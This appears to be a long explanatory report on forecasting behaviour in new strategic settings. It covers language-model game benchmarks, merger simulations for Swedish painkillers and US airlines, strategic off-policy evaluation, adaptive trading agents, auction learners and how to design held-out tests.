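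Even a model's strength is harder to predict in a particular game than on average. Each model does better in some games than its overall strength suggests and worse in others, and this variation is about a third as large as the variation in overall strength. Without Llama-3.3-70B, which is far weaker than the others, the figure rises to about two thirds, though with wide uncertainty. Five measures of a game's complexity explain only about a third of the variation across games for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. The ranking also depends on the scoring. Counting wins instead of chips gives a ranking that correlates at only 0.77 with the original.

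The results give some evidence about how well moves can be predicted, because the researchers could compute an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games and check each decision against it. The strongest models chose a move with no loss against an equilibrium opponent in 98% of decisions on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest. For the weakest models, the figures were 89% and 69%. A forecaster who assumes equilibrium play could therefore rule out many moves for a strong model, but couldn't choose between equally good ones and would be wrong more often about a weak model. This approach would be most useful for the games in which the models differed most, but those games were too large to solve.

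Models of similar strength also agreed on the same decision more often than models from the same company. This suggests that one strong model's choices could help predict another's, but *GENSTRAT* does not test such forecasts.

A further experiment measured how much a player gains from knowing an opponent's full strategy. Three language models wrote programs to play 20 of the games, and other models played against these programs, sometimes with the program's full strategy added to the rules. Knowing the strategy gained players 0.72 chips per game on average, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.30. In five games where the researchers could calculate the best response, they scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.81 to 1.02 when it knew the strategy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.71 to 1.01, where scores above 1 reflect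 sampling error. Llama-3.3-70B, which could not work out how to exploit the strategy, scored 0.53 with or without it.

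## How well do forecasts hold up when real rules or markets change?

Forecasts are harder to test in real markets than in laboratory games, which researchers can repeat under new rules as often as they need. A real market usually changes once, and nobody can rerun it without the change. Company mergers still allow some tests, because competition authorities want to know how a merger will affect prices before they approve it, and anyone with sales records can check the forecast afterwards. These tests use data from real firms and customers, unlike the experiments with human subjects in the previous section.

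A merger changes the payoffs of the game. Products and customers may stay the same, but a firm that used to lose sales to a rival now owns that rival. If the market has had no similar merger before, its past prices can't show directly how the firm will respond. Economists therefore often use *merger simulation*, an equilibrium forecaster with some numbers estimated from past data.

### How a merger simulation works

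Suppose Ann and Ben own the only two bakeries in a town. Each charges 10 for a loaf and sells 8 loaves an hour. The analyst starts by estimating demand from past prices and sales. Suppose the records show that when Ann raises her price by 1, she loses two sales, one of which goes to Ben. Her sales are then

q_A = 18 − 2p_A + p_B,

where p_A and p_B are the two prices, and Ben's sales follow the same pattern.

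The analyst rarely knows what a loaf costs to make, but can infer it by assuming *Bertrand competition*, in which each baker chooses the most profitable price given the other's price. If Ann raised her price by 0.1, she would gain 0.1 on each of about 8 loaves, but sell 0.2 fewer loaves and lose the profit on them. At her most profitable price, the gain and loss are equal, so her profit per loaf must be 4. Since she charges 10, a loaf must cost her 6.

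Finally, the analyst recalculates prices under the new ownership. If Ann buys Ben's bakery, she keeps the profit from customers who move between the two. When both bakeries charge p, each sells 18 − p loaves and earns a profit of (p − 6)(18 − p), which is highest when p is 12. The analyst therefore forecasts a 20% price rise.

With many firms and products, the same reasoning gives one equation for each product j:

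q_j + Σ_k (p_k − c_k) ∂q_k/∂p_j = 0.

Here c_k is the cost of product k, and ∂q_k/∂p_j is the change in sales of product k for each unit increase in the price of product j. The sum covers every product the firm owns. A merger adds the partner's products to the sum, and the analyst solves all the equations again.

The forecast depends heavily on how the analyst assumes Ann and Ben set prices. If they had already been maximising their joint profit, a price of 10 would imply a cost of 2 instead of 6, and the merger would change nothing. The same prices and sales fit both assumptions, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as cost records, to choose between them. The forecast also depends on whether the merger lowers costs. If the cost of a loaf fell by 25%, from 6 to 4.5, the price would rise to 11.25 instead of 12.

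### Swedish painkillers

In 2009, GlaxoSmithKline bought AstraZeneca Tika, the only other firm selling non-prescription paracetamol (acetaminophen) in Sweden. Two economists had run a merger simulation for the Swedish competition authority during its investigation. They settled the method and the main price forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, which is rare in this field. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2013) compares those forecasts with prices in the two years after the merger.

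Their data were monthly sales from the state pharmacy monopoly for 1995 to 2008, covering about 43 products a month. They assumed that buyers switch most readily between products with the same active substance and the same form, such as ordinary or fizzy tablets. They estimated two versions of this demand model, one in which each buyer purchases a single unit and one in which each spends a fixed amount. A 1% price increase reduced a product's sales by an average of 12.4% in the single-unit version but only 2.7% in the fixed-spending version.

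They also considered two assumptions about the firms. Under Bertrand competition, each firm maximised its own profit, while under partial coordination, it gave its rivals' profits 75% as much weight as its own. The table shows the forecast increase in paracetamol prices for each combination, along with the model's implied pre-merger profit margin.

| Demand | Firms' behaviour | Implied margin | Price rise, costs unchanged | Price rise, costs 25% lower |
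|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spending | Bertrand competition | 49% | 34.0% | 4.7% |
| Fixed spending | Partial coordination | 76% | 28.4% | −0.1% |
| Single unit | Bertrand competition | 16% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Single unit | Partial coordination | 54% | 16.1% | 9.0% |

The forecasts ranged from no change to 34%, so one of them was likely to be fairly close. But Björnerstedt and Verboven had reason to prefer the fixed-spending version in advance, because the margins it implied were broadly in line with cost information from the companies. The single-unit version implied margins well below what that information indicated.

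The competition authority approved the merger anyway. It expected the coming pharmacy deregulation to attract new sellers, and it cited the simulation as evidence that prices would not rise significantly. The simulation supported that conclusion only if the merger cut costs substantially. The forecast was accurate but had little value for the decision because the authority did not act on it.

Within a month of the merger, the average price of paracetamol rose from about 1.5 to 2 kronor per tablet. Björnerstedt and Verboven compared the two years before the merger with the two years after and put the increase at 42%. The price had risen by only about 7% over the two years before the merger, so a forecast that extended that trend would have missed most of the jump. The preferred simulation predicted a 34% increase, which was much closer.

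The merger forecast was less accurate about individual firms and their rivals. The next table compares what happened with the preferred model's forecasts, which assume Bertrand competition and unchanged costs. Björnerstedt and Verboven calculated most of these detailed forecasts after the merger, using the same method.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AZT's prices | +21% | +43% |
| GSK's prices | +60% | +46% |
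| Ibuprofen prices | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Aspirin prices | +0.8% | +11% |
| Paracetamol's market share | −7.1 points | −3.3 points |
| Ibuprofen's market share | +3.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Aspirin's market share | +3.3 points | −1.6 points |

The forecast for AZT was too low and the one for GSK too high, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the average. The likely source is the demand model, in which a merged firm sets the same margin on all its products. GSK had the smaller market share and the lower margin before the merger, so the model predicted a larger price increase for it. Björnerstedt and Verboven suspect that real firms don't equalise their margins.

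A new rule on pack sizes may also explain some of the errors. The Swedish medical products agency required smaller packs of painkillers because it thought they were too widely available. The merged firm cut its packs from 30 tablets to 20 but lowered the price of one bestseller only from 41.5 to 38.5 kronor, which raised the price per tablet by 39%. The firm blamed higher packaging costs. Björnerstedt and Verboven found this implausible because aspirin sellers also had to shrink their packs and did not raise prices nearly as much.

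Still, aspirin prices rose by 11%. If smaller packs raised paracetamol prices by a similar amount, the merger's effect was about 29%. Ibuprofen prices barely changed, and using them for comparison instead gives an effect of 42%. The forecast of 34% lies between these figures, so these comparisons don't show whether it was too high or too low.

The version Björnerstedt and Verboven published in 2016 gives similar results, with a 40% rise for the merging firms and more than 10% for some rivals. They consider partial collusion and a cost increase after the merger as explanations for the remaining errors.

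### US airlines

Merger simulation did worse for US airlines. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, simulated five mergers from the 1980s and compared the forecasts with observed fares. The standard method, which accounts only for how the change in ownership affects each firm's incentives, was generally not accurate. Peters then added post-merger information to find the sources of the error, and concluded that an important part came from airlines not setting prices in the way the method assumed.

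A 2003 working paper with the same title covered six mergers and reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that the change in ownership explained a large part of the price changes, and that changes in costs or firms' behaviour explained most of the rest. Both versions found that ownership alone does not fully explain the price changes, but their differences show how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of cases and methods. In a 2023 master's thesis, *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, Linder wrote that retrospective studies had largely not settled how accurate standard simulations are, and that recent papers such as Peters's had only begun to address the question.

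Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, used both a simulation and a forecast learned from past changes in competition to study three more recent airline mergers. These were Delta and Northwest (2008), United and Continental (2010), and American and US Airways (2013). They made both forecasts years after the mergers but used only data from before them.

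The learned forecast was based on routes where the number of airlines had changed before the mergers. When a route went from two airlines to one, fares rose by 2.9% to 6.2% and the number of seats fell by 16% to 28%. If a merger has the same effect as any other loss of a competitor, it should raise fares and reduce the number of seats.

The simulation assumed Bertrand competition and a demand model in which passengers distinguish between nonstop and connecting flights. If each merged airline also achieved the lower of its two partners' costs, fares would fall by 2.9% to 5.1%.

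To measure what happened, Aryal and colleagues first repeated a standard analysis that compares the affected routes with other routes. Fares fell by 4% to 7.5% and seats increased by 16% to 29%, so the learned forecast was wrong about the direction of both changes. When they analysed changes from one period to the next, the effect on fares almost disappeared and the effect on seats was much smaller. Compared with these second results, the learned forecast of fares was still too high, and the fares simulated with full cost savings were too low.

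The learned forecast may have erred because an airline that leaves a route usually takes its planes with it, while a merged airline keeps both fleets. Both events reduce the number of competitors by one, so a forecaster that recorded only that number would treat them as the same change.

The simulation's error has at least two possible explanations. The mergers may have saved less money than the simulation assumed, or they may have saved that much but also weakened competition enough to keep fares up. Aryal and colleagues point out that stable fares are consistent with both. An airline that defends a merger by claiming large savings therefore has to explain why passengers did not benefit from them.

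Rivals can respond to a merger by changing their flights as well as their fares, but standard *merger simulations* keep every airline's service fixed. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) used data from the second quarter of 2006 to fit a model in which airlines choose between nonstop and connecting service, then simulated three later mergers. The model also accounted for the reasons behind airlines' existing choices. A rival that offers only connections on a route may do so because nonstop flights would cost it too much, and is then unlikely to start them just because two competitors merge. With this adjustment, the simulated results matched what happened after the mergers.

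### Why there is little field evidence

Large mergers are rare, and studies often examine the same ones. Remer and Orchinik (2024) analysed four mergers, including all three in Aryal and colleagues' study. If two such studies agree, they do not independently confirm each other, because anything unusual about the mergers they share would affect both.

The mergers that take place are also not a random sample, because authorities try to block those they expect to raise prices most. Forecasts for blocked mergers can't be checked, so tests tend to cover mergers that seemed harmless or had some offsetting benefit. The Swedish case was unusual because the authority approved a merger between the only two sellers of a product.

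Even after a merger, nobody can observe what prices would have been without it, so researchers estimate them from similar routes or products that the merger did not affect. For the three airline mergers, average fares on the affected routes fell about 1%, from $228.25 to $226.33, while those on the comparison routes rose about 5%, from $185.65 to $195.75. A simple comparison therefore suggests that the mergers lowered fares by about 6%.

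That estimate is correct only if, without the mergers, fares on both groups of routes would have changed by the same percentage. Aryal and colleagues found signs that the groups were following different trends before the mergers. They also note that airlines may be more likely to merge where demand is falling, and falling demand would lower fares there even without a merger.

The mergers may also have affected the comparison routes. Remer and Orchinik found that fares rose on routes where only one of the merging airlines had competed, probably because the mergers made coordinating with other airlines more attractive. Aryal and colleagues' comparison group can include such routes. If the mergers raised fares there, fares on the affected routes would seem to have fallen by comparison, even if the mergers had not lowered them. Remer and Orchinik also found that the estimated effects could change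 with the statistical method, and that each method had possible biases.

These problems matter most when the effect is small. Björnerstedt and Verboven cite earlier research on five mergers of consumer brands that found price increases of about 3% to 7%. A change in demand or fuel costs could easily hide an effect of that size, and the periods compared for Delta and Northwest fall on either side of the 2008 financial crisis. The price jump in Sweden was large and sudden enough to stand out, but the exact increase was still uncertain because pack sizes changed.

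### Evaluating a new rule when people adapt to it

A bank considering a new lending rule can use its records of thousands of past decisions to estimate how much profit the rule would make. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The estimate can be inaccurate because applicants respond to the rule. If the bank starts to give more weight to debt, some people will pay off their debts before applying, so the new applicants will differ from those in the records.

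*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that depends on when a bank reveals its approval rule. If the rule is public, applicants adjust their finances before they apply, and the bank sees only the result. Two applicants with the same debt might have started with very different amounts, and the bank could not tell which of them would respond to a new rule. Under *local disclosure*, people apply before they know the rule. The bank records their original details and gives each rejected applicant a short list of possible changes, with the chance of approval after each. The applicant can then make one of the changes and reapply, or do nothing.

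The choice reveals how costly the applicant finds it to change. In the model, each applicant picks the option with the highest value of

π(x) − αd(x, x_b),

where x_b is the applicant's original record, x is the record after a change and π(x) is the chance of approval. The function d gives the standard effort that the change requires, which the bank must know and which is the same for everyone. The number α measures how much the effort matters to this particular applicant, and the bank doesn't know it.

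Suppose Ann's original record gave her a 20% chance of approval, and the bank rejected her. The bank tells her that paying off a small debt would raise her chance to 50% and paying off a large one would raise it to 70%. The standard efforts are 1 for the small debt and 3 for the large one. If Ann pays off the small debt, α must be below 0.3, because otherwise she would have done nothing, and above 0.1, because otherwise she would have paid off the large one.

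Suppose a new rule would raise Ann's chance to 90% if she pays off the large debt and leave her other chances unchanged. She would pay off the large debt if her α is below 0.2 and the small one if it is above. The bank can't tell whether her α is above or below 0.2, but it can estimate how common each value is from the choices of many applicants. Vo and colleagues assume that α follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, whose centre depends on the applicant's original record.

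The bank then estimates its profit under the new rule. It predicts the profit from each kind of applicant and corrects the prediction using its errors on past cases. Each past case receives the weight

w = probability of this sequence of events under the new rule / probability under the old rule,

where the sequence includes the original decision, the applicant's response and the final decision. A case that would be twice as common under the new rule therefore counts twice as much.

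Vo and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow if either the profit predictions become accurate or the old rule gave every relevant sequence some chance of occurring. But the model of how applicants respond has to be right in either case. To avoid the Lucas critique, the bank also has to assume that the distribution of α stays the same when the rule changes.

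Several other assumptions may be hard to meet in practice. Applicants must act independently and consider only the changes on their list. An applicant who changes their record must also be as profitable to the bank as one who had that record from the start. This would fail if, for example, people who pay off a debt just to get a loan were less reliable than people who never had the debt. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden differences are common in real settings.

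Both tests of the method used only simulated responses. One used invented applicants and invented behaviour. The other started from 1,000 records in a German credit dataset, used a generative model to create 200,000 more, and simulated how the applicants would respond and how much profit each would bring. In both tests, the estimates approached the true values as the number of applicants grew. When the method was deliberately given the wrong values for applicants' sensitivity to effort, its profit estimates were wrong.

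A further test included 1,000 simulated applicants who did not follow the assumed behaviour and could switch to a random record if none of the listed changes was worth making. The bank could identify these responses because they were not on the list, and the method discarded them. The error shrank as more applicants who followed the model joined the data, but the 1,000 also became a smaller share of the total. If a constant share of real applicants behaved this way, more data would probably not remove the error. Applicants who reject every listed change tend to be those who find change hardest, so discarding their responses makes the remaining applicants look more willing to adapt than the whole group.

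## What helps a forecaster cope with a new game?

Unlike a company in a one-time merger, a trading program plays many games, so its designers can prepare it for unfamiliar ones and let it adjust as it plays. They can train its forecaster on many groups of opponents, update it with results from the new game, discard it when its errors rise, or start from a theory of how the players behave. Each method works only under certain conditions.

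### Training on varied opponents

A forecaster trained on one group of opponents may learn patterns peculiar to that group. Training on several groups reduces the influence of patterns that appear in only one. Pardoe and Stone trained a fixed forecaster this way. It matched or beat one trained only on the 2006 final until about eight of the final's games were available for training.

The fixed forecaster did well because new data were scarce. In experiments with one group of opponents, a newly trained forecaster needed about eight games to come fairly close to its lowest error and about 30 to reach it, but a tournament round had only 16. A fixed forecaster avoids the large early errors that come from having few games, but it has a transfer penalty that doesn't shrink as the round goes on. It is the better choice as long as that penalty is smaller than the extra error a new forecaster makes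 from having too little data.

Varied training helps less when the new opponents are unlike any of the training groups. Pardoe (2011), in *Adaptive Trading Agent Strategies Using Market Experience*, extended the earlier four-group experiment to nine groups, including one made up mostly of simple programs that students had written for a class. These programs did little long-term planning, which made component prices erratic. Forecasters trained on any one of the other groups predicted this group's component prices with errors 28% to 34% higher than those of a forecaster trained on the group itself. A forecaster trained on the students' games did even worse on the other groups, with errors between a third higher and twice as high as those of each group's own forecaster.

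Penalties for computer prices were smaller but reached 29%, compared with 10% in the four-group experiment. The largest penalty came from training on games between six copies of the 2010 TacTex, with no variety among opponents, and testing on the 2010 final.

These penalties can cost an agent a lot of money. Pardoe ran games with two copies of TacTex against four copies of another strong agent. Both TacTex copies first used a standard forecaster trained on the original four groups. He then gave one of them a computer-price forecaster trained on 30 games of exactly the group it was playing in. That copy earned $0.80 million more per game than the other when the opponents were TacTex-10, and $0.99 million more when they were Deep Maize. Replacing the component-price forecaster instead added $0.26 million against TacTex-10 and made no real difference against Deep Maize.

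### Combining old games with new ones

A designer can use data from both old and new games. Pardoe and Stone tested two ways of combining them on the 2006 final, using 150 practice games against other groups as the old data.

One method adds a small share of the old data to all of the new. To choose the share, the program leaves out one new game at a time, trains on the remaining new games plus 0% to 5% of the old data, and forecasts the game it left out. It uses the share with the lowest average error. When two games from the final were available, the best share was 5%, or 7.5 old games. When 15 were available, it was 1%, or 1.5 old games. Old data outweighed new data by almost four to one at the start but made up only about a tenth of the total by the end. Each share was a sample from all 150 old games, so even a small one kept the variety of opponents.

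The other method keeps several forecasters and takes a weighted sum of their predictions:

forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅g.

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are predictions from forecasters each trained on one old group, f₄ is from a forecaster trained on all three, and g is from one trained on the final's completed games. Linear regression finds the weights that best fit those completed games. Suppose f₄ is a price rise of 6% with a weight of 0.5, g is a rise of 2% with a weight of 0.4, and the other weights are zero. The combined forecast is then a rise of 3.8%. The weights add up to 0.9, which might mean that prices move less in this group than in the old groups.

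The new forecaster has already trained on the games used to set the weights, so it would look more accurate than it is and receive nearly all the weight. Pardoe and Stone avoided this by testing, on each game, a version of the forecaster trained only on the other games.

Neither method was significantly better than the fixed forecaster for the first four games. Once six were available, the weighted sum had the lowest error, and its advantage was statistically significant.

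Both methods assume that opponents play the same way throughout the round. Pardoe and Stone drew the training games at random from the 16 instead of taking them in order. This is fair only if the agents weren't changing, and Pardoe and Stone saw no sign of a trend. The methods would be harder to use in a live tournament because training takes a long time and the breaks between games are short. Pardoe also notes that, under the rules since 2007, agents have not been allowed to see the full records of the current round, so an agent would have to estimate average computer prices from the daily highs and lows.

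Old data can also help in a market with no history of its own, such as one for a new product. Pardoe and Stone point out in *Designing Adaptive Trading Agents* that an agent entering such a market may have records from similar markets or be able to simulate plausible markets. Using these records to learn about a different market is a form of *transfer learning*. The hard part is working out which records are relevant.

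In his thesis, Pardoe developed a method that weights each old record separately. It repeatedly fits a forecaster to the old and new records together and lowers the weights of the old records, especially those the forecaster predicts worst. Cross-validation on the new records determines how far to lower the weights. The method then keeps those weights fixed while it builds the final forecaster.

This worked even when the old records came from very different games. When the only old records were from the students' games, 50 records from the new market were enough to forecast component prices accurately. But those 50 records were a random sample from many games, so they probably contained more information than 50 records from a single game would have.

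Pardoe also measured how TacTex's profits changed when it used forecasters trained on a few complete games against its current opponents. The table gives the change per game, in millions of dollars, compared with using the standard fixed forecasters.

| New games available | Trained on new games only | Trained on old and new games |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.29 | +0.23 |
| 8 | +0.14 | +0.36 |

With only four new games to train on, ignoring the old data was worse than not adapting at all. Combining old and new data gave a gain in both cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant over 30 test games. With 30 new games to train on, the gain was $1.12 million, and the combination achieved between a fifth and a third of that.

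When the old and new records came from the same group of agents, the method was less accurate than reusing the old forecaster, because fixing the old records' weights prevented it from making full use of them. Pardoe therefore recommends checking whether the agents are the same before using the method.

### Correcting forecasts during a game

Methods that learn from completed games can't help in the first game against a new group. Kiekintveld and colleagues designed Deep Maize to adjust its forecasts while a game is in progress.

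The forecaster starts with a *nearest-neighbour* forecast. It finds past days with similar recent prices, price trend, customer demand and date, then averages what followed them. Each matching day must come from a different game, so a single unusual game can't dominate the forecast.

Deep Maize searches an archive of 95 tournament games and another of 45 games of *self-play*. In self-play, the agent played against itself and kept updating its forecasts with the most recent games. Kiekintveld and colleagues expected this process to move towards an equilibrium, which might resemble a final among six strong competitors more closely than the earlier rounds did.

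Each archive gives a probability that an offer at a particular price will win a customer's order. The agent combines the two and corrects the result with the formula

P = a(bP₁ + (1 − b)P₂) + c,

where P₁ comes from the tournament games and P₂ from self-play. The number b sets how much each archive counts, while a and c correct errors that the two have in common. The agent searches for the values that would best have predicted which of its own recent offers won against the current opponents.

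Suppose an offer has a 70% chance of winning based on the tournament games and a 40% chance based on the self-play games. With b at 0.9, the blend is 67%. But the current opponents have been charging less than those in the archives, and the agent has won only five of its last ten offers of this kind. With a at 0.9 and c at −0.1, the forecast falls to 50%.

The agent compares such corrections by their *logarithmic score*, the average logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. For these ten offers, a forecast of 67% scores −0.75 and one of 50% scores −0.69, so the agent would choose the correction. Other values of a, b and c would fit these offers equally well, and the agent needs results at several prices to tell them apart. The agent also leaves the forecast unchanged at prices where it has made no recent offers, so the correction does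 not help at the start of a game.

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of the forecaster, one that predicted price levels and one that predicted prices relative to recent ones. The correction reduced the errors of both on the 2005 final. In simulated games, it raised profits by $1.5 million per game for the price-level version and $2.3 million for the relative version.

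Adding self-play games to the tournament archive barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts, and forecasts from self-play games alone were almost always worse. The likely reason is that self-play did not produce games much like a real final. The online scoring identified the poor forecasts and limited their effect.

The relative version with the correction had the lowest error overall, but the price-level version with the correction earned $0.3 million more per game. Kiekintveld and colleagues suggest that the price-level forecasts covered a wider range of possible prices and so reflected the real uncertainty better. This may have led the agent to delay some purchases until it knew more. The difference in profit is small, though, and they report no test of its significance.

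### Detecting a change of strategy

Recent results improve a forecast only while they reflect how the opponents play now. If an opponent switches strategy, a forecaster that averages over the whole game will be slow to adapt. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues tested DriftER, a program that monitors for such a switch and then starts learning again.

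DriftER buys electricity in a simulated energy market from another trading competition, PowerTAC, where each timeslot represents an hour. It learns how likely a bid at each price is to succeed, then records how often its predictions are wrong. Its estimate of the error rate allows for the number of predictions so far, and should fall as predictions accumulate if the opponent's strategy stays the same. If the estimate rises in at least m of the last n timeslots, DriftER discards its model and learns a new one. Requiring several rises prevents a few unlucky bids from causing a restart, but also delays the response to a real change.

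In the main experiment, the opponent bid 20 for the first 100 timeslots and 34 after that. DriftER could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35. At first its three highest bids beat the opponent, but after the switch only 35 did. In one run, DriftER noticed the switch after 10 timeslots and spent another 25 learning a new model. Over ten longer runs, it took 33 timeslots on average to notice. Adding the 25 for relearning gives 58 timeslots without a reliable model, more than a third of the 150 left in the game.

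An earlier method, MDP-CL, which compares its old and new models every 25 timeslots, took 85 timeslots on average to detect the switch. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also tested the wholesale-bidding part of the 2013 PowerTAC champion, which had no way to detect a switch. DriftER earned 16% more than this program, and 29% more when the opponent's bids varied randomly around 20 and then 34. MDP-CL earned slightly more than DriftER in both cases despite detecting the switch more slowly, but profits varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance.

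A change can also go unnoticed if it doesn't affect the results of the program's current bids. If the opponent had dropped from 34 to 20, a program that always bid 35 would have kept winning. Its predictions would have stayed correct, and it would never have discovered that 25 was now enough. DriftER therefore continues to make some random bids even when it has a good model. This costs money as long as the opponent hasn't changed.

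The experiments used one opponent, which switched once from one simple strategy to another. If the opponent had switched every 50 timeslots, DriftER would usually have been out of date, because detection and relearning take longer than that on average. DriftER also keeps no copy of a discarded model, so it would have to relearn a strategy that the opponent returned to. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest using transfer learning to retain some information from the old model.

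### Starting from theory

When a forecaster has no data from a new game, a theory of how the players behave can provide a starting point. For example, the forecaster can *pre-train* a model on games simulated from the theory, then *fine-tune* it, or continue its training, on real results. Manning and Horton instead gave a language model instructions based on theories of strategic reasoning, without retraining it. Pardoe's thesis tests a related method for a seller who auctions many copies of a new item one at a time.

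Before each auction, the seller chooses a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. The best choice depends on the bidders' behaviour, which the seller doesn't know. A learning program uses earlier results at similar prices to forecast the revenue at each possible reserve price. It usually chooses a price with a high forecast, but sometimes tries others to learn more.

The theory describes bidders who dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and who bid according to an equilibrium strategy. Pardoe simulated many groups of these bidders, with different values for the item and degrees of loss aversion. He argues that adding many simulated auctions to the seller's records would probably work badly because they would outweigh the real ones, so he used the simulations in two other ways.

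The *tuned* learner begins with revenue estimates for 11 reserve prices, chosen for their high revenue across the simulated groups. Each estimate counts for no more than about four real auctions, so real results soon outweigh it. The *Bayesian* learner relies on the theory throughout. It has a list of 10,000 possible groups of bidders and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after every auction.

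Pardoe tested both on simulated bidders. This let him control how wrong the theory was, but the tests can't show how wrong it would be about real people. The table gives average revenue per auction over 1,000 auctions. The fixed reserve price is the one that did best in the original simulations.

| Bidders in the test | Fixed reserve price | Learner without theory | Tuned learner | Bayesian learner |
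|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the theory assumed | 0.367 | 0.385 | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| Narrower range of bidders | 0.335 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.414 |

When the theory was right, both learners that used it beat the one that didn't, largely because they tried fewer bad reserve prices. Within 100 auctions, the tuned learner reached a level of revenue that the learner without theory needed at least 500 auctions to match.

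The bidders in the second row still followed the equilibrium strategy, but their values and loss aversion fell within narrower ranges than the theory allowed. The Bayesian learner often matched them to the wrong group on its list and kept choosing a poor reserve price. More auctions could not fix this, because no group on the list behaved like these bidders. The tuned learner could correct its starting estimates and still had the highest revenue.

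Pardoe also replaced some of the bidders with others who bid at random. As the share of random bidders grew, the learner without theory improved relative to the other two, and the Bayesian learner was often the worst of the three. The theory slowed the tuned learner in these tests by leading it to try the wrong reserve prices first. Even so, the tuned learner was never the worst, and its average revenue was never more than 0.0065 below the best.

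A theory can also include how bidders change over time. When Pardoe let the bidders' characteristics drift slightly after each auction, the tuned learner's revenue fell from 0.405 to 0.379. Giving less weight to older results raised it to 0.383. Retuning the learner on simulated bidders who drifted in the same way, and keeping its starting estimates at full weight, raised it to 0.394.

Bidders may also learn to exploit a seller who adapts, for example by refusing high prices early so that later prices come down. Pardoe tested this in a different auction, in which a bidder can end the sale immediately by paying a "buy-it-now" price set by the seller. He used an evolutionary search to find bidding strategies that worked well against the tuned learner. The seller's average profit fell by about 0.1 per auction whichever method the seller used. The tuned learner still earned 0.414 per auction,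 compared with 0.397 for the best fixed price and 0.391 for the learner without theory.

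## How should a test on new games be designed?

Whether any of these methods works for a forecaster depends on how its next games differ from its old ones, so users need to test the forecaster on that kind of change. The order of the steps matters because a designer can't make some of the choices fairly after seeing the results.

Suppose Ann buys used cameras at first-price auctions and wants a program that forecasts the highest rival bid before she bids. She has records from 20 auction houses, which all use the same rules but have different regular bidders. She plans to use the program at houses she has never visited.

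### State what will change

Ann should first write down what will be new, what will stay the same and which forecast she will score. She might claim that at an auction house with unfamiliar bidders and the usual rules, the program will forecast the highest rival bid more accurately than an average of past bids would. A test of this claim would not show how accurately the program forecasts bids under second-price rules.

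Ann should then vary one thing at a time. If the program did badly at an auction house with both unfamiliar bidders and a reserve price, she couldn't tell which was responsible. After testing each change separately, she still needs to test them together. Suppose an unfamiliar bidder always offers $400 when there is no reserve price. Ann could test the program against this bidder without a reserve price, and against familiar bidders with a reserve price of $500, but neither test would show whether the new bidder responds to a reserve price by offering more or by staying away.

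Each extra change doubles the number of combinations, so three changes need eight conditions and five need 32. Ann will have to limit herself to the combinations she expects to meet.

### Hold out whole environments

Ann should set aside whole houses, say three of the 20, rather than a random selection of records, and not use them until the final test. She can develop the program on the other 17 by repeatedly training it on 16 of them and testing it on the one left out.

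Different auction houses can still share bidders. If a dealer bids at a test house and at two training houses, part of the test environment is already in the training data. Ann can remove that dealer's auctions from the training data or hold out all three houses together. She also has to look for bidders who appear under more than one name and for different bidders who use the same bidding software.

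### Three ways to choose the test games

The choice of houses determines what the test can show.

| How Ann chooses the test houses | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of houses she might visit | An estimate of the average error across that list |
| By a measured property, such as the number of bidders, taking the houses with the most extreme values | A claim about how the program copes when that property goes beyond its training range |
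| By searching for houses or inventing bidders that make the program fail | A claim that certain weaknesses exist, but not how common they are |

A random sample can only represent the list it comes from. If all 20 houses are in large cities, the result won't support a claim about small towns. Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If one of the 20 houses is very unusual, a random choice of three will leave it out 85% of the time.

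Designers can make sure a test includes extreme cases by selecting them deliberately. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes to test programs that predict how road users will move. One function measures a property of each scene, and another uses the measurements to decide which scenes to hold out. In one benchmark, the property is a safety score, which is high when other vehicles' paths cross the car's path. The 15% of scenes with the highest scores form the test set.

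For comparison, they also split the same scenes at random. The table gives the error, which is the distance in metres between a vehicle's actual final position and the closest of six predictions. "Familiar" scenes resemble the training scenes but were not among them. The baseline is a small learned model with no information about the road or other vehicles.

| Forecaster | Random split, familiar | Random split, test | Safety split, familiar | Safety split, test |
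|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.56 | 10.69 | 10.96 | 11.29 |
| AutoBot | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.76 | 3.35 |
| Wayformer | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.11 | 2.36 |

Under the random split, the familiar and test errors are almost the same. Under the safety split, the test error is 21% higher for AutoBot and 11% higher for Wayformer. The baseline's error rises by only 3%, but it was already high. Navarro and colleagues therefore score each forecaster against both the baseline and its own results under the random split.

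These error figures don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Wayformer's test error is 2.36 under the safety split, close to its 2.33 under the random split. The 11% rise in its error from familiar to unfamiliar scenes comes mostly from a low error on the familiar ones, which were probably easier because the split had removed the most dangerous scenes. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the researchers would need to train a second copy of Wayformer on some of the removed scenes, then test both copies on the rest.

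Unusual scenes can be easier than familiar ones. Another of the benchmarks holds out unusual road layouts, which are mostly straight roads with few junctions. The baseline's error was about 5% lower on these than on the familiar layouts.

If Ann holds out the three houses with the most bidders, she should check how else they differ from the rest. They may also sell more expensive cameras, so a large error could come from either difference. Navarro and colleagues checked for this when they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, and found that the number of relevant ones stayed about the same.

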